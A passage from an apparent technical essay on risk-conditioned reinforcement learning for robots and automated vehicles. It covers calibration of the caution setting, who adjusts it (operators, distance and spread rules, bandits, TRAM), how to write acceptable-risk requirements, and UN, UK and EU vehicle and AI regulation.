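Three steps with scores of 0.1 give a total of 0.271. The system accepts the run if the total is below a threshold. Otherwise, it abstains, searches again or asks a person. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that runs that are accepted but fail stay below a target share of all tasks.

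The main test used an agent built from public text passages and a simple counting tool, without a commercial language model. The agent was calibrated under normal conditions, then tested with harder searches and more frequent tool tasks. The target was 8%.

| Method | Accepted failures after the shift |
|---|---|
| Scores only the final answer | 35.5% |
| Scores the prompt and the search | 14.5% |
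| Scores the whole run, fixed threshold | 22.9% |
| Full method | 5.5% |

The fixed threshold failed because the calibration runs no longer resembled the new ones. The full method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current one, and becomes more cautious when few do. It met the target but intervened in 86.4% of tasks.

The 5.5% is also a share of all tasks, including those in which the system intervened. It accepted only 13.6% of tasks, so about 40% of the runs it accepted contained a failure. A user who sees only accepted answers would care about the 40%. The conditions were extreme, with searches failing in 91% of tasks, but the same gap between the failure rate over all tasks and the rate over accepted ones can appear in any system that meets a harm limit by acting less often.

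No calibration method can guarantee its target after an arbitrary shift. Opoku and Banahene give an approximate bound that widens as new runs differ more from the old ones. In a separate test, the margin on the 8% target was typically 67.5 percentage points after the shift, which is too wide to certify anything. The bound is more useful as a warning that the system needs new calibration data. Opoku and Banahene recommend reporting the intervention rate alongside the risk.

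### A calibration table for a delivery robot

The robot and all the numbers below are invented. Engineers trained the robot at α values of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then ran 10,000 simulated deliveries at each setting in dry weather and 10,000 in heavy rain. Harm means contact with a person. The bounds are one-sided at 95% confidence. The last three columns are for dry weather.

| α | Contacts, dry | Rate per 1,000, dry | Upper bound, dry | Contacts, rain | Rate per 1,000, rain | Upper bound, rain | Delivered | Gave up | Median time |
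|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (below training range) | 14 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 29 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 52% | 48% | 24 min |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 84% | 16% | 19 min |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 95% | 5% | 15 min |
| 0.37 (between trained values) | 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 13 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 97% | 3% | 13 min |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 19 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 98% | 2% | 12 min |
| 0.75 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 24 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 99% | 1% | 11 min |
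| 1 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 44 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 99% | 1% | 11 min |

Within the trained range, contacts rise steadily with α, and 0.37, a value not used in training, fits the pattern. Below the range, contacts no longer follow this pattern, because the robot stalls on pavements and people walk into it. The operator should therefore block settings below 0.1. There is also no reason to use α = 1, since it doubles the contacts in dry weather without delivering more parcels or saving time. The difference between two and three contacts at the cautious end is too small to support any conclusion.

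Suppose the operator wants at most 2 contacts per 1,000 deliveries. The boldest setting whose upper bound meets this limit is 0.75 in dry weather and 0.25 in rain. In rain, the measured rate at 0.5 is below 2, but its upper bound is above 2.

The setting is chosen using seven bounds, each with up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 35%. Raising the confidence of each bound to 99.3% lowers that maximum to 5%. The bound for α = 0.25 in rain then rises from 1.6 to 1.9, so the robot can still use that setting in either weather, though it will abandon about one dry-weather delivery in twenty.

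## Who or what changes the setting in operation

The delivery robot in the calibration table could run at α = 0.75 in dry weather but needed 0.25 in rain. Someone, or some rule, has to notice the rain and change the number. A person in charge has control only as far as the setting passes four tests:

- The behaviour responds. A new setting changes what the machine does in the situations it actually meets.
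- The response is predictable. The person knows beforehand which way the behaviour will move and roughly how far.
- The change comes in time, before the harm that prompted it.
- The change can be reversed. Putting the number back restores the earlier behaviour, and the machine hasn't got into a position it can't leave.

A sweep of the risk setting tests the controller's response and predictability. It reveals little about timing or reversal, because each run keeps one setting from start to finish.

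### Choosing by hand

An operator can choose a setting for a whole mission, for each part of a site, or from moment to moment. Choosing per mission is the easiest to support, because the policy then runs as it did in training and in the sweep, with one value throughout. Choi and colleagues ran their office robot this way. Choosing for each part of a site means marking zones on a map in advance, for example with a low α near a school entrance. Nobody has to react quickly, but the setting now changes during a trip. Choosing from moment to moment depends on how quickly the operator reacts. If a supervisor takes three seconds to notice a problem and lower α, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 4.5 metres in that time.

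In *UPPS-RL*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Yang (2025) tested how a simulated four-legged robot responds to a setting chosen by hand. Yang trained the robot with Schneider and colleagues' method, using a setting that runs from −1.5 (aggressive) to 1.5 (conservative). The robot had to walk forward at 1 metre per second over various obstacles, with 40 trials for each obstacle and setting. Each table cell gives the percentages of trials in which the robot refused, failed and succeeded.

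| Setting | 8 cm step up | 20 cm pit | 12 cm step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (conservative) | 95 / 0 / 5 | 90 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 80 / 20 |
| 0.8 | 55 / 0 / 45 | 5 / 42.5 / 52.5 | 0 / 65 / 35 |
| 0 | 7.5 / 2.5 / 90 | 0 / 20 / 80 | 0 / 65 / 35 |
| −0.8 | 2.5 / 7.5 / 90 | 0 / 5 / 95 | 0 / 45 / 55 |
| −1.5 (aggressive) | 0 / 15 / 85 | 0 / 15 / 85 | 0 / 40 / 60 |

On the step up, the setting does what its labels suggest. Caution produces refusals and boldness produces attempts, some of which fail. (On a 5 cm step it had no effect at all, because the robot always climbed it.)

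The setting's effect is less predictable at the pit. Failures rose from 20% to 42.5% when the setting moved from 0 to 0.8, a change meant to make the robot more careful. They fell to 5% at 1.5, where the robot mostly refused to try, and were also 5% at −0.8, where it nearly always succeeded. On the step down, the robot never refused at the most conservative setting and failed twice as often as at the most aggressive one, so an operator who saw a steep drop ahead and chose 1.5 would have made a fall more likely.

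Yang attributes the problem with the step down to the training program, which ended an episode as soon as the robot rolled over, so penalties for collisions and stumbles had no time to build up. Falls lowered the predicted returns as a whole instead of adding a tail of very bad ones, so a cautious setting had little to act on. Yang still concludes that the setting gives a smooth trade-off between performance and safety, but these results support that conclusion only for the step up, not for the other two obstacles.

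The sign of the setting is also a hazard, because positive values are conservative in the results but described as more aggressive in the text explaining the formula. Schneider and colleagues' paper had a similar inconsistency. Anyone who installs such a policy should label the two ends of the setting in words and check them with a test run, since a reversed sign would give an operator the opposite of what they asked for.

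### Changing the setting partway through

Suppose a vehicle starts across a junction at α = 0.9, and an operator lowers α to 0.25 when it is halfway across. In training, episodes at 0.25 mostly ended with the vehicle waiting at the line, so the network was rarely trained on being in the middle of the junction at that setting. It might stop the vehicle in front of oncoming traffic, and the vehicle would still be in the junction when the operator raised α again.

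The critic makes this harder because it predicts returns as though α will stay constant until the end. With α at 0.9, it may rate highly a fast approach that is safe only if the vehicle also finishes boldly. If a rule then lowers α near every obstacle, the vehicle finishes cautiously and the fast approach is no longer safe. The vehicle on the foggy road had the same fault.

Choi and colleagues redrew α for stored experience, which helps with the lack of practice because it trains the cautious settings on states that only bold driving reached. A training program could also change α at random moments within an episode. The critic would then learn the average effect of later changes, but α would no longer be the CVaR level of the whole trip. A simpler precaution is to apply a change only where the machine can safely slow down or stop, such as before it enters a crossing.

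### Adjusting caution by distance

Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023), in *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, gave the choice of α to a rule. Their simulated boat has a laser scanner with a range of 10 metres, and the rule is

α = distance to the nearest obstacle / 10 metres,

with α = 1 when nothing is within range. At 5 metres the boat plans for the worst half of outcomes, and at 1 metre for the worst tenth. The boat isn't a full risk-conditioned policy, because its network was trained risk-neutrally and α only selects which predicted quantiles to average.

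The table shows results from 500 random layouts with ten obstacles and eight vortices.

| α | Reached the goal | Left the area | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 29% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 7% | 15% |
| 1 | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| Set by distance | 81% | 4% | 15% |

With the setting fixed at cautious, the boat often left the area to avoid obstacles. Because the distance rule was cautious only when something was near, it did not send the boat away from its goal, and it had about as few other failures as the middle settings. Its three-point lead over the best fixed setting is small enough to be due to chance. In an easier test with fewer obstacles and vortices, the boat reached the goal 95% of the time with the distance rule and 94% of the time with three of the four fixed settings.

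The scanner can't detect currents, so a boat drifting into a vortex in open water stays at α = 1. Even when the scanner detects an obstacle, the boat can have little time to react. The simulated vortices reach 5 to 10 metres per second at the edge of their cores. At 5 metres per second, the current alone carries the boat across the scanner's range in two seconds. In that time, the boat makes four decisions and can turn by about 60 degrees.

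### Adjusting caution by the spread of predicted returns

In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022) used the critic's predictions as the warning signal. Their drone weighs 27.5 grams and detects obstacles with four laser beams, so it misses anything between them. They compare the drone to a pilot who is more cautious landing in a storm than cruising in fair weather.

Ten times a second, the program measures the spread V of the bad half of the predicted returns. V is the average squared gap between each quantile in the lower half and the median. When V rises, the program lowers α, and when V falls, it raises α. The published procedure updates two weights at each step, but the updates add up to a simple formula:

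α = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−D)), where D = D₀ − (V − V₀).

V₀ is the spread at take-off, and D₀ is a starting value that puts α close to 1. With D₀ = 4, for example, α starts at 0.98, then falls to 0.55 when the spread has risen by 4 and to 0.12 when it has risen by 8. α never goes below 0.1.

Under this formula, α returns to its starting value whenever the spread does, but take-off conditions affect the whole flight. A drone that takes off in a cluttered corner starts with a large V₀, so it stays bold at a spread that would have made it cautious had it taken off in the open. The rule would also need retuning if the rewards were rescaled, because doubling them all quadruples V.

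In 100 simulated rooms with twelve obstacles, the adaptive drone reached its goal in 70% of flights and collided in 15%. With α fixed at 0.1, the drone collided about as often (17%) but reached its goal in only 59% of flights, and it took 18.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.8 for the adaptive drone. The risk-neutral drone collided in 41% of flights. In real rooms, each method was flown 15 times. The adaptive drone and the one fixed at 0.1 succeeded every time, and the adaptive drone was faster in all three rooms. The risk-neutral drone collided five times. Adapting α didn't help in the corner of a U-shaped obstacle, where every version got stuck. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon attribute this to a lack of such shapes in training.

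*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, a 2026 review, repeats the finding that the adaptive drone succeeds more often than fixed policies, and cites the method as a way to reduce collisions without losing efficiency. Later tests are less favourable. Zhang and colleagues tried both the distance rule and the spread rule on their simulated boat and drone, using standard training and their own varied training. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

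| Task and training | Best fixed α | Distance rule | Spread rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat (hard), standard | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.3% |
| Boat (hard), varied | 82.7% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Drone, standard | 70.2% | 63.3% | 68.7% |
| Drone, varied | 84.0% | 75.7% | 84.0% |

A rule beat the best fixed setting only once, when the distance rule reached 74.0%, which is one extra success in 150 runs. The comparison favours the fixed settings somewhat, because the best of several was chosen after the results were known. Still, an operator who had tested a few fixed values would have gained almost nothing from either rule. The distance rule gave the drone with varied training its lowest collision rate, 5.2% against 7.5% for the best fixed α, but more flights never arrived.

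Zhang and colleagues blame partial information. Similar sensor readings can precede very different outcomes, so no formula based on the readings can set the right level of caution. Tuning may also have hurt the spread rule's performance on the boat. In the original studies, the boat's rewards for collisions and for reaching the goal are twice the drone's, which would make V about four times as large.

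A related method adjusts the attitude to risk during training. Zhang, Corcodel and Zhao (2025), in *Bipedalism for Quadrupedal Robots*, taught a four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs, which frees the front legs to push carts and carry loads. The training program set the attitude to risk according to the coefficient of variation of the predicted returns, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. At the junction this is about 1.9 for going and 0.9 for creeping. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change this ratio, which avoids one weakness of the drone's rule, but the ratio becomes huge when the mean is close to zero, even if nothing dangerous is near. Zhang, Corcodel and Zhao describe the adjustment as balancing worst-case caution against performance. *DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also makes its adjustment during learning, but it adjusts caution about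 what the agent doesn't yet know. Such methods may produce a better policy, but they don't let whoever is in charge of the finished robot choose how cautious it should be.

### Trying policies until one works

Zeng and Dixit let a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, choose among separately trained policies by their results. They had two cautious policies, trained with α = 0.05 and α = 0.25, and a risk-neutral one. The selection method is a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, which a gambler can compare only by playing them. The robot walks for a short stretch with each policy and then keeps choosing the one with the highest value of

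average reward + √(2 × variance × L / n) + 3RL / n.

Here n is the number of times the robot has tried the policy, R is the range of possible rewards, and L is a quantity that grows slowly as the trials go on. The last two terms are a bonus for uncertainty. A policy with few trials gets a large bonus, so the robot tries it again before giving up on it.

On flat ground the robot settled on the risk-neutral policy within about two minutes. The table shows the results on a ramp and on artificial grass with soccer cones hidden underneath.

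| Terrain | Policy | Success rate | Reward per second | Share of choices after two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 0% |
| Ramp | α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 100% |
| Ramp | Risk-neutral | 30% | 1.18 | 0% |
| Grass | α = 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 | 0% |
| Grass | α = 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 | 53% |
| Grass | Risk-neutral | 55% | 1.09 | 47% |

On the ramp, the bandit selected the best policy by both measures. On the grass, it dropped the policy that was most likely to stay upright. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the bandit uses the training reward, so it doesn't select a safer policy that earns less. Scoring policies over short stretches probably contributed too. Over trials of up to 80 seconds, the cautious policy stayed up for 77 seconds on average, compared with 59 for α = 0.25 and 64 for the risk-neutral one. Multiplying these times by reward per second gives totals of roughly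 78, 67 and 70, so scoring whole trials might have reversed the choice. On Zeng and Dixit's project page, however, the cautious policy stops advancing when a cone traps the robot's foot.

The bandit also has to try risky policies to learn how they perform. A quarter of the way through the ramp trials, it was still choosing the risk-neutral policy 54% of the time, although that policy completed the ramp in only 30% of separate tests. This is tolerable for a robot that can fall and get up again, but not for one carrying boiling water past people.

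### Stating the risk after training

All of these methods adjust caution about a risk that someone defined before training. Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, in *TRAM*, start from a different need. A robot is already trained when its owner marks off a new forbidden area, and nobody wants to retrain it. Their method, TRAM, keeps a library of risk-neutral policies trained on different tasks. For each policy j and action a, it computes

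score = Q_j(s, a) − c × ρ_j.

Q_j is the return expected on the new task after taking action a and then following policy j. The risk ρ_j depends on how much time that policy spends in forbidden states. The operator chooses the weight c. The program takes the action that scores highest across all policies in the library, so the active policy can change at every step.

For a forbidden area, the risk is ρ_j = −log(τ − m), where m is the policy's discounted share of time in the area and τ is a limit. Suppose τ is 25%, and one policy has a return of 10 but spends 20% of its time in the area, while another has a return of 8 and spends 2% there. Their risks are 3.0 and 1.5, so the program selects the safer policy once c exceeds about 1.3. An optional hard threshold excludes any policy whose risk is too high, whatever its return.

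TRAM cut failures from 85% to 26% on a simulated two-jointed arm with a new danger zone. In a navigation task, it cut the chance of entering a new circular zone from 50.2% to 20.9%. It did both without retraining, and the operator could specify a kind of risk that CVaR of the original return would have missed.

This may be partly because the program computes ρ_j once per policy, not for the robot's current position. A policy that usually stays clear of the zone gets the same small penalty even when the robot is right beside the zone. Switching between policies can also produce a path that none of them would have taken alone, so the stored risks may not describe the combined behaviour. Chehade and colleagues analyse this mismatch and identify the variety of the library and the accuracy of the risk estimates as the two main limits. If the hard threshold excludes every policy, the robot needs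 a fallback.

One argument for a risk-neutral library is that cautious training can remove routes that would later prove useful. A risk-conditioned policy keeps the bold routes too, so the two approaches could be combined by using one network at several settings as the library.

### How the systems do on the four tests

| System | Does behaviour respond? | Is the response predictable? | Does it come in time? | Can it be reversed? |
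|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legged robot, setting chosen by hand | Yes, on harder obstacles | Not in the pit or on the step down | Depends on the operator | Not tested |
| Boat, distance rule | Yes, near obstacles | The formula is clear, its effect on success isn't | Only for obstacles in range | α recovers as the boat moves away |
| Drone, spread rule | Yes | Depends on the critic and the take-off point | Updates ten times a second | α recovers when the spread does |
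| Go2, bandit | Yes, by switching policies | Follows reward, not safety | About two minutes | Slowly, because old results still count |
| TRAM | Yes, if the library contains a safer option | Only as good as the risk estimates | At once, after someone states the risk | Yes, by setting c back |

The entries on reversal mostly cover changing the risk setting back, because none of these experiments switched a machine to cautious during a bold manoeuvre and measured how well it recovered.

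### How much to leave to a rule

Automatic adjustment is easiest to justify where conditions change faster than a person can follow or where nobody can see them. Zeng and Dixit tested their policies in eight changed simulations, and no level of caution was best in all of them. α = 0.05 did best with drifting sensor errors and delayed commands, α = 0.25 with altered friction, and the risk-neutral policy on an incline. An operator watching from a distance couldn't have known which of these conditions the robot faced.

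The objection is that whoever writes the rule decides how much risk other people bear. In the distance rule, the choice to divide by 10 metres determines how cautiously the boat passes a swimmer 3 metres away. Because that choice looks like an engineering detail, the person responsible for the boat may never hear of it. The rule also sets α to 1 when the scanner detects nothing, as if nothing were nearby.

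Yang's thesis shows how an automatic rule can inherit faults from the setting it controls. A second network estimates the danger, and the program moves the setting linearly from aggressive at an estimate of 0 to conservative at 0.8. On a 12 cm step up, the robot refused in 97.5% of trials and failed in the rest, whereas at the fixed aggressive setting it succeeded in 57.5% and failed in 37.5%. On a 12 cm step down, where caution makes falls more common, the robot failed in 50% of trials under the automatic rule, no better than the 40% at the fixed aggressive setting.

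Defenders of automatic adjustment can reply that designers can restrict the rule to settings that passed calibration, make it fall back to a cautious setting when a sensor fails, and record every change with the reading that caused it. Restricting the settings limits how aggressively the machine can act if the rule is wrong. The fallback helps when a sensor is known to have failed, but not when a working sensor misses a hazard. The record does not prevent harm, but it lets investigators find out whether a person or the rule had chosen the setting before an accident.

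The invented delivery robot's safety depends on how reliable the warning signal is. In rain, it touched someone 0.9 times per 1,000 trips at α = 0.25 and 2.4 times at 0.75. Suppose a rain sensor selects 0.25 when it detects rain and 0.75 otherwise, and misses one rainy trip in five. The average in rain is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 1.2, within the operator's limit of 2. With the upper bounds of 1.6 and 3.4, the average stays within the limit only if the sensor misses no more than about 22% of rainy trips. The calibration should therefore include the sensor's error rate. It should also include trips in which α changes partway through, because a sweep of fixed settings can't reveal a fault that appears only during such a change.

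It is sensible for a person to set the range of α for each site and for the rule to adjust α within it. The rule could lower α immediately but raise it only after a period without warnings, which would limit the harm from a flickering sensor. The rule must not lower α below the calibrated range, because the delivery robot caused more contacts at 0.05 than at 0.1.

### Access to the setting and a separate limit

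A risk-conditioned policy contains all the behaviour it learned, and one number selects it, whereas a policy trained only for caution has little aggressive behaviour to bring out. A worker in a hurry, a software fault or an intruder could change that number and make the machine aggressive without retraining or altering the network. A security check that compares the stored weights with an approved copy would not detect the change. The same applies to language models such as the one that Liu, Wu and colleagues trained, where a higher α made the worst replies more harmful.

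Access to the setting needs the same protection as access to the controls. Anyone nearby might be allowed to make the machine more cautious within the tested range, while raising α could require an authorised person. The program that passes α to the network should reject values outside the approved range, because the network will accept any number. Designers could also remove the unwanted settings by using Groom and colleagues' method to train a student to copy the teacher only at approved settings. The bold behaviour would then help the teacher explore but never reach the machine that people use.

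A separate safety limit protects against a wrong setting, whoever chose it. Yang added a recovery policy that takes over when the estimated danger exceeds 0.8 and walks the robot in the direction that looks safest. On the 12 cm step up, it returned the robot to safe ground in 90% of trials, and none failed. When an ordinary walking policy took over instead, 17.5% of trials failed, compared with 2.5% with no takeover. Yang attributes such extra failures to the ordinary policy's aggressive movements during the switch.

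However, Yang's recovery policy isn't fully separate from the risk setting, because the same danger estimate determines both the setting and when the recovery policy takes over. If the estimate wrongly stays at zero, the robot walks at its most aggressive setting and the recovery policy never starts. A bumper that cuts the motors, or a speed cap that uses its own distance sensor, would still work in that case. The limit's own action must also be safe, and cutting the motors is safe for a slow wheeled robot but not for a drone in the air.

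## Writing an acceptable-risk requirement

Locking the setting still leaves someone to decide which values stay available. "Acceptably safe" doesn't settle it, because two engineers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the machine passes. A requirement that they can check has to state:

- the harm, as an event that a test can count
- the unit of exposure, such as a kilometre, a trip or an hour
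- the maximum rate of harm per unit
- the confidence with which a test must show that rate
- the operating conditions
- the permitted range of settings
- the default setting
- who may change the setting, and how far

The unit of exposure is easy to get wrong. A limit per kilometre favours a vehicle that drives mostly on motorways, where it passes few pedestrians, and it allows more injuries as the fleet grows. A yearly limit for the whole fleet becomes stricter for each vehicle as more are added.

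### From an injury rate to a range of settings

In this example, which uses invented figures, a town plans to run 50 driverless shuttles, each controlled by a risk-conditioned policy and covering 40,000 kilometres a year. The council will accept at most one injury to a pedestrian or cyclist every two years. Engineers turn that limit into a test in four steps.

1. The fleet drives 2 million kilometres a year, so one injury in two years is 0.25 injuries per million kilometres.
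2. Injuries are too rare to count, so the engineers count contacts with people instead. At the shuttles' low speeds they expect at most one contact in ten to injure someone, which makes the limit 2.5 contacts per million kilometres.
3. In street trials, contacts were up to twice as common as the simulator predicted. The limit in the simulator is therefore 1.25 per million kilometres.
4. They simulate 20 million kilometres for each of five settings in each of two conditions, and want 95% confidence in all ten results together. A setting then passes with at most 12 contacts.

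The council adds a second limit. No more than 2% of trips may block a traffic lane for over a minute.

| α | Contacts, dry daylight | Contacts, rain or darkness | Trips that blocked a lane | Median trip in dry daylight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 6% | 21 min |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 1% | 17 min |
| 0.5 | 6 | 11 | 1% | 15 min |
| 0.7 | 10 | 19 | under 1% | 14 min |
| 0.9 | 36 | 70 | under 1% | 14 min |

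The most cautious setting fails because it blocks traffic, and the boldest because it hits people. In between, the shuttle may use 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in dry daylight but only 0.3 and 0.5 otherwise. The policy would also accept 0.6, but behaviour can jump between two tested values, so the engineers permit only the values they tested. The requirement might then read:

> On the mapped town streets, without snow or ice, a shuttle shall have at most 2.5 contacts with people outside it per million kilometres, at 95% confidence, at every setting it offers. It shall accept only α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.7 only in dry daylight. It shall start every trip at 0.3. Passengers may choose 0.5, and only the control room may choose 0.7. It shall not exceed the speed limit or pass a red light at any setting. Any change to the reward, the network or the sensors suspends the list of settings until the maker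 repeats the tests.

The words "at every setting" matter because a limit on the fleet's average would let some shuttles exceed it. The town could run half its dry-weather kilometres at 0.3 and half at 0.9. The average would be about 1 contact per million simulated kilometres, under the limit of 1.25, but the shuttles at 0.9 would have a rate of 1.8. Cautious passengers would in effect offset the added risk from bold ones, and a pedestrian can't tell which kind of shuttle is coming.

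Steps 2 and 3 are the weakest parts of the calculation because the 95% confidence doesn't cover them. If one contact in five caused an injury, the limit would halve, a setting could have at most three contacts, and no setting would pass in rain or darkness. A bolder shuttle may also hit people at higher speed, so the engineers should estimate the share of contacts that cause injury at the boldest setting they mean to permit.

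### Why α can't be the limit

A rule such as "α must not exceed 0.5" guarantees almost nothing about harm, though a regulator might prefer it because it is shorter, and software can enforce it before every trip. In the opening junction example, where a collision had a return of −50, a vehicle at α = 0.5 crept forward and collided in 1% of crossings. Suppose a second manufacturer sets that return to −20, perhaps to make its vehicle hesitate less. At α = 0.5 its vehicle also complies with the rule, but going now scores 7 and creeping scores 6.46, so it goes and collides in 5% of crossings.

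Heavier traffic or a fault in the policy, like the one that made the simulated boat crash at a cautious α, can also change the collision rate. A rule about α therefore makes sense only as the last step of a requirement, after tests have measured the rate of harm at each value for one version of the software in stated conditions.

Limits on harm and bans on particular actions have gaps of their own.

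| What the rule limits | How someone checks it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The setting | Software reads it before each trip | Any change in the reward, the traffic or the network |
| Measured harm | A count over millions of kilometres | Single reckless acts, and harms that nobody counts |
| Forbidden actions | One camera recording or log entry | Driving that is legal but too fast for the situation |

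A ban is the only one of the three that an inspector can enforce after a single event. But driving at the speed limit past a row of parked cars can be dangerous without breaking any rule, and breaking a rule is sometimes safer, as when a car crosses a solid line to avoid a child. The shuttle's requirement uses all three because it would take years of measuring the contact rate to find out that one setting runs red lights, and a ban on running them wouldn't keep the shuttle from passing cyclists too closely.

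### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

Instead of limiting α, a regulator could prescribe how a robot must calculate risk. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs their robot may cause. The risk measure determines the size of the deposit. Banking provides a precedent, since the Basel Committee replaced value-at-risk with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

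Majumdar and Pavone start from the assumption that all costs are in money, and add six axioms. Four are the coherence conditions, restated for costs. The other two are:

- **Comonotone additivity.** If the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the deposit for the pair must equal the sum of the separate deposits, because neither robot offsets the other's bad days.
- **Law invariance.** If two robots have the same probabilities of the same costs, their deposits must be equal, whatever events cause those costs.

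A popular measure, the mean plus a multiple of the variance, satisfies only law invariance and can favor the worse of two controllers. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with four equally likely disturbances. The first controller's costs under them are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but its costs vary more, so its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second.

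The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted mixtures of CVaRs at different levels. The axioms rule out the entropic measure and risk-seeking settings like those of the ANYmal robot. But they allow the ordinary mean, CVaR at every level, and planning for the worst case, although Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. An agency that adopted all six axioms would still have to choose a number that sets how much caution to require.

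Majumdar and Pavone raise several objections to their own proposal. Pooling costs has a clear meaning for two robots, but a less clear one for a humanoid that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, because it can't do the two tasks separately. They therefore ask whether both axioms about combining costs should apply to such low-level control. They recommend an iterated objective for tasks with many steps, though they acknowledge that its scores are hard to interpret. They suggest learning the risk measure from how people judge risk in the task at hand. This leaves open whose judgement to use, such as the passenger's or the pedestrian's in the case of a self-driving car.

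Two of the assumptions are also awkward for vehicles that share a street. Measuring costs in money requires putting a price on injuries. And if an injury costs the same whoever suffers it, law invariance requires the same deposit for a shuttle that endangers its passenger as for one that endangers a cyclist equally. Someone who thinks passengers may accept risks for themselves but not for others will want a measure that distinguishes the two kinds of risk, or a separate limit for each.

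### What vehicle rules fix

Regulators of automated vehicles require manufacturers to prove that the vehicle drives as well as a good human driver, but they have not prescribed a risk measure.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Both require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must do this with a safety management system and a safety case, a documented argument with its supporting evidence. An approval authority or a designated assessor then reviews the case. The January draft of the technical regulation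 sets no single performance metric, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. Lawyers and engineers are already working out how to apply it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Workshops on ADS Implementation* (2026) records a first meeting on 15 October.

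For a vehicle with an adjustable setting, this approach fixes the standard but leaves the manufacturer to define most of the requirement, including which harm to count, its acceptable rate and the range of settings. If the standard applies to the system as a whole, that would most naturally mean a safety case must cover every setting a passenger can select, because a case based only on the default would not show that the most aggressive setting is safe.

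Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes acceptability part of its legal test for self-driving. A vehicle passes if it can travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The test therefore tolerates some risk of breaking traffic law. It also depends on the location and circumstances of the intended travel, so a vehicle could pass in one town and fail in another, much as the shuttle's range of settings changes with the weather. These provisions are not yet in force.

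The Act doesn't define "acceptably". It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that aims to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

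In the draft, "careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought it too low for machines. Others thought a higher standard would delay vehicles that could save lives, and one noted that an over-cautious vehicle might provoke human drivers to drive more aggressively.

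The department also considered and rejected a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to provide the data, collision rates differ between types of road, and the figures are available only after a vehicle is in service. The department cites a study of Waymo's American robotaxis that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, but that study drew on 56.7 million driverless miles.

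The shuttle example has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Even if the fleet hit nobody, it would need about seven months of service to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than 2.5 contacts per million kilometres. That is a good reason not to make a numerical limit the only test before approval. But a manufacturer that offers several settings still needs a limit, because otherwise it cannot decide where the range of settings should stop.

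The draft's ten principles describe behaviour instead, and two of them bear directly on an adjustable setting. Vehicles should comply with speed limits and other traffic law, which rules out a profile that speeds. They should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so a setting that made passengers safer but cyclists less safe could fail even if total injuries fell. The regulated company is responsible for compliance. Under section 47 of the Act, the person in the driving seat, or "user-in-charge", commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself, with some exceptions.

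### Residual risk in European law

The European Union's type-approval rules for automated driving use a similar standard. Manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and over its lifetime. So a tested range of risk settings would have to stay valid through every software update.

Article 9 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks until they can judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must also test the systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they define in advance. The Act sets no threshold itself, so providers have to write their own requirement, much like the shuttle's. These duties mostly don't apply to cars, which have their own type-approval law, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements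 into account when it makes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

As passed, the Act's high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The dates may have changed since then, and the current ones are in the latest consolidated text of the Act.

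### Tesla's driving profiles

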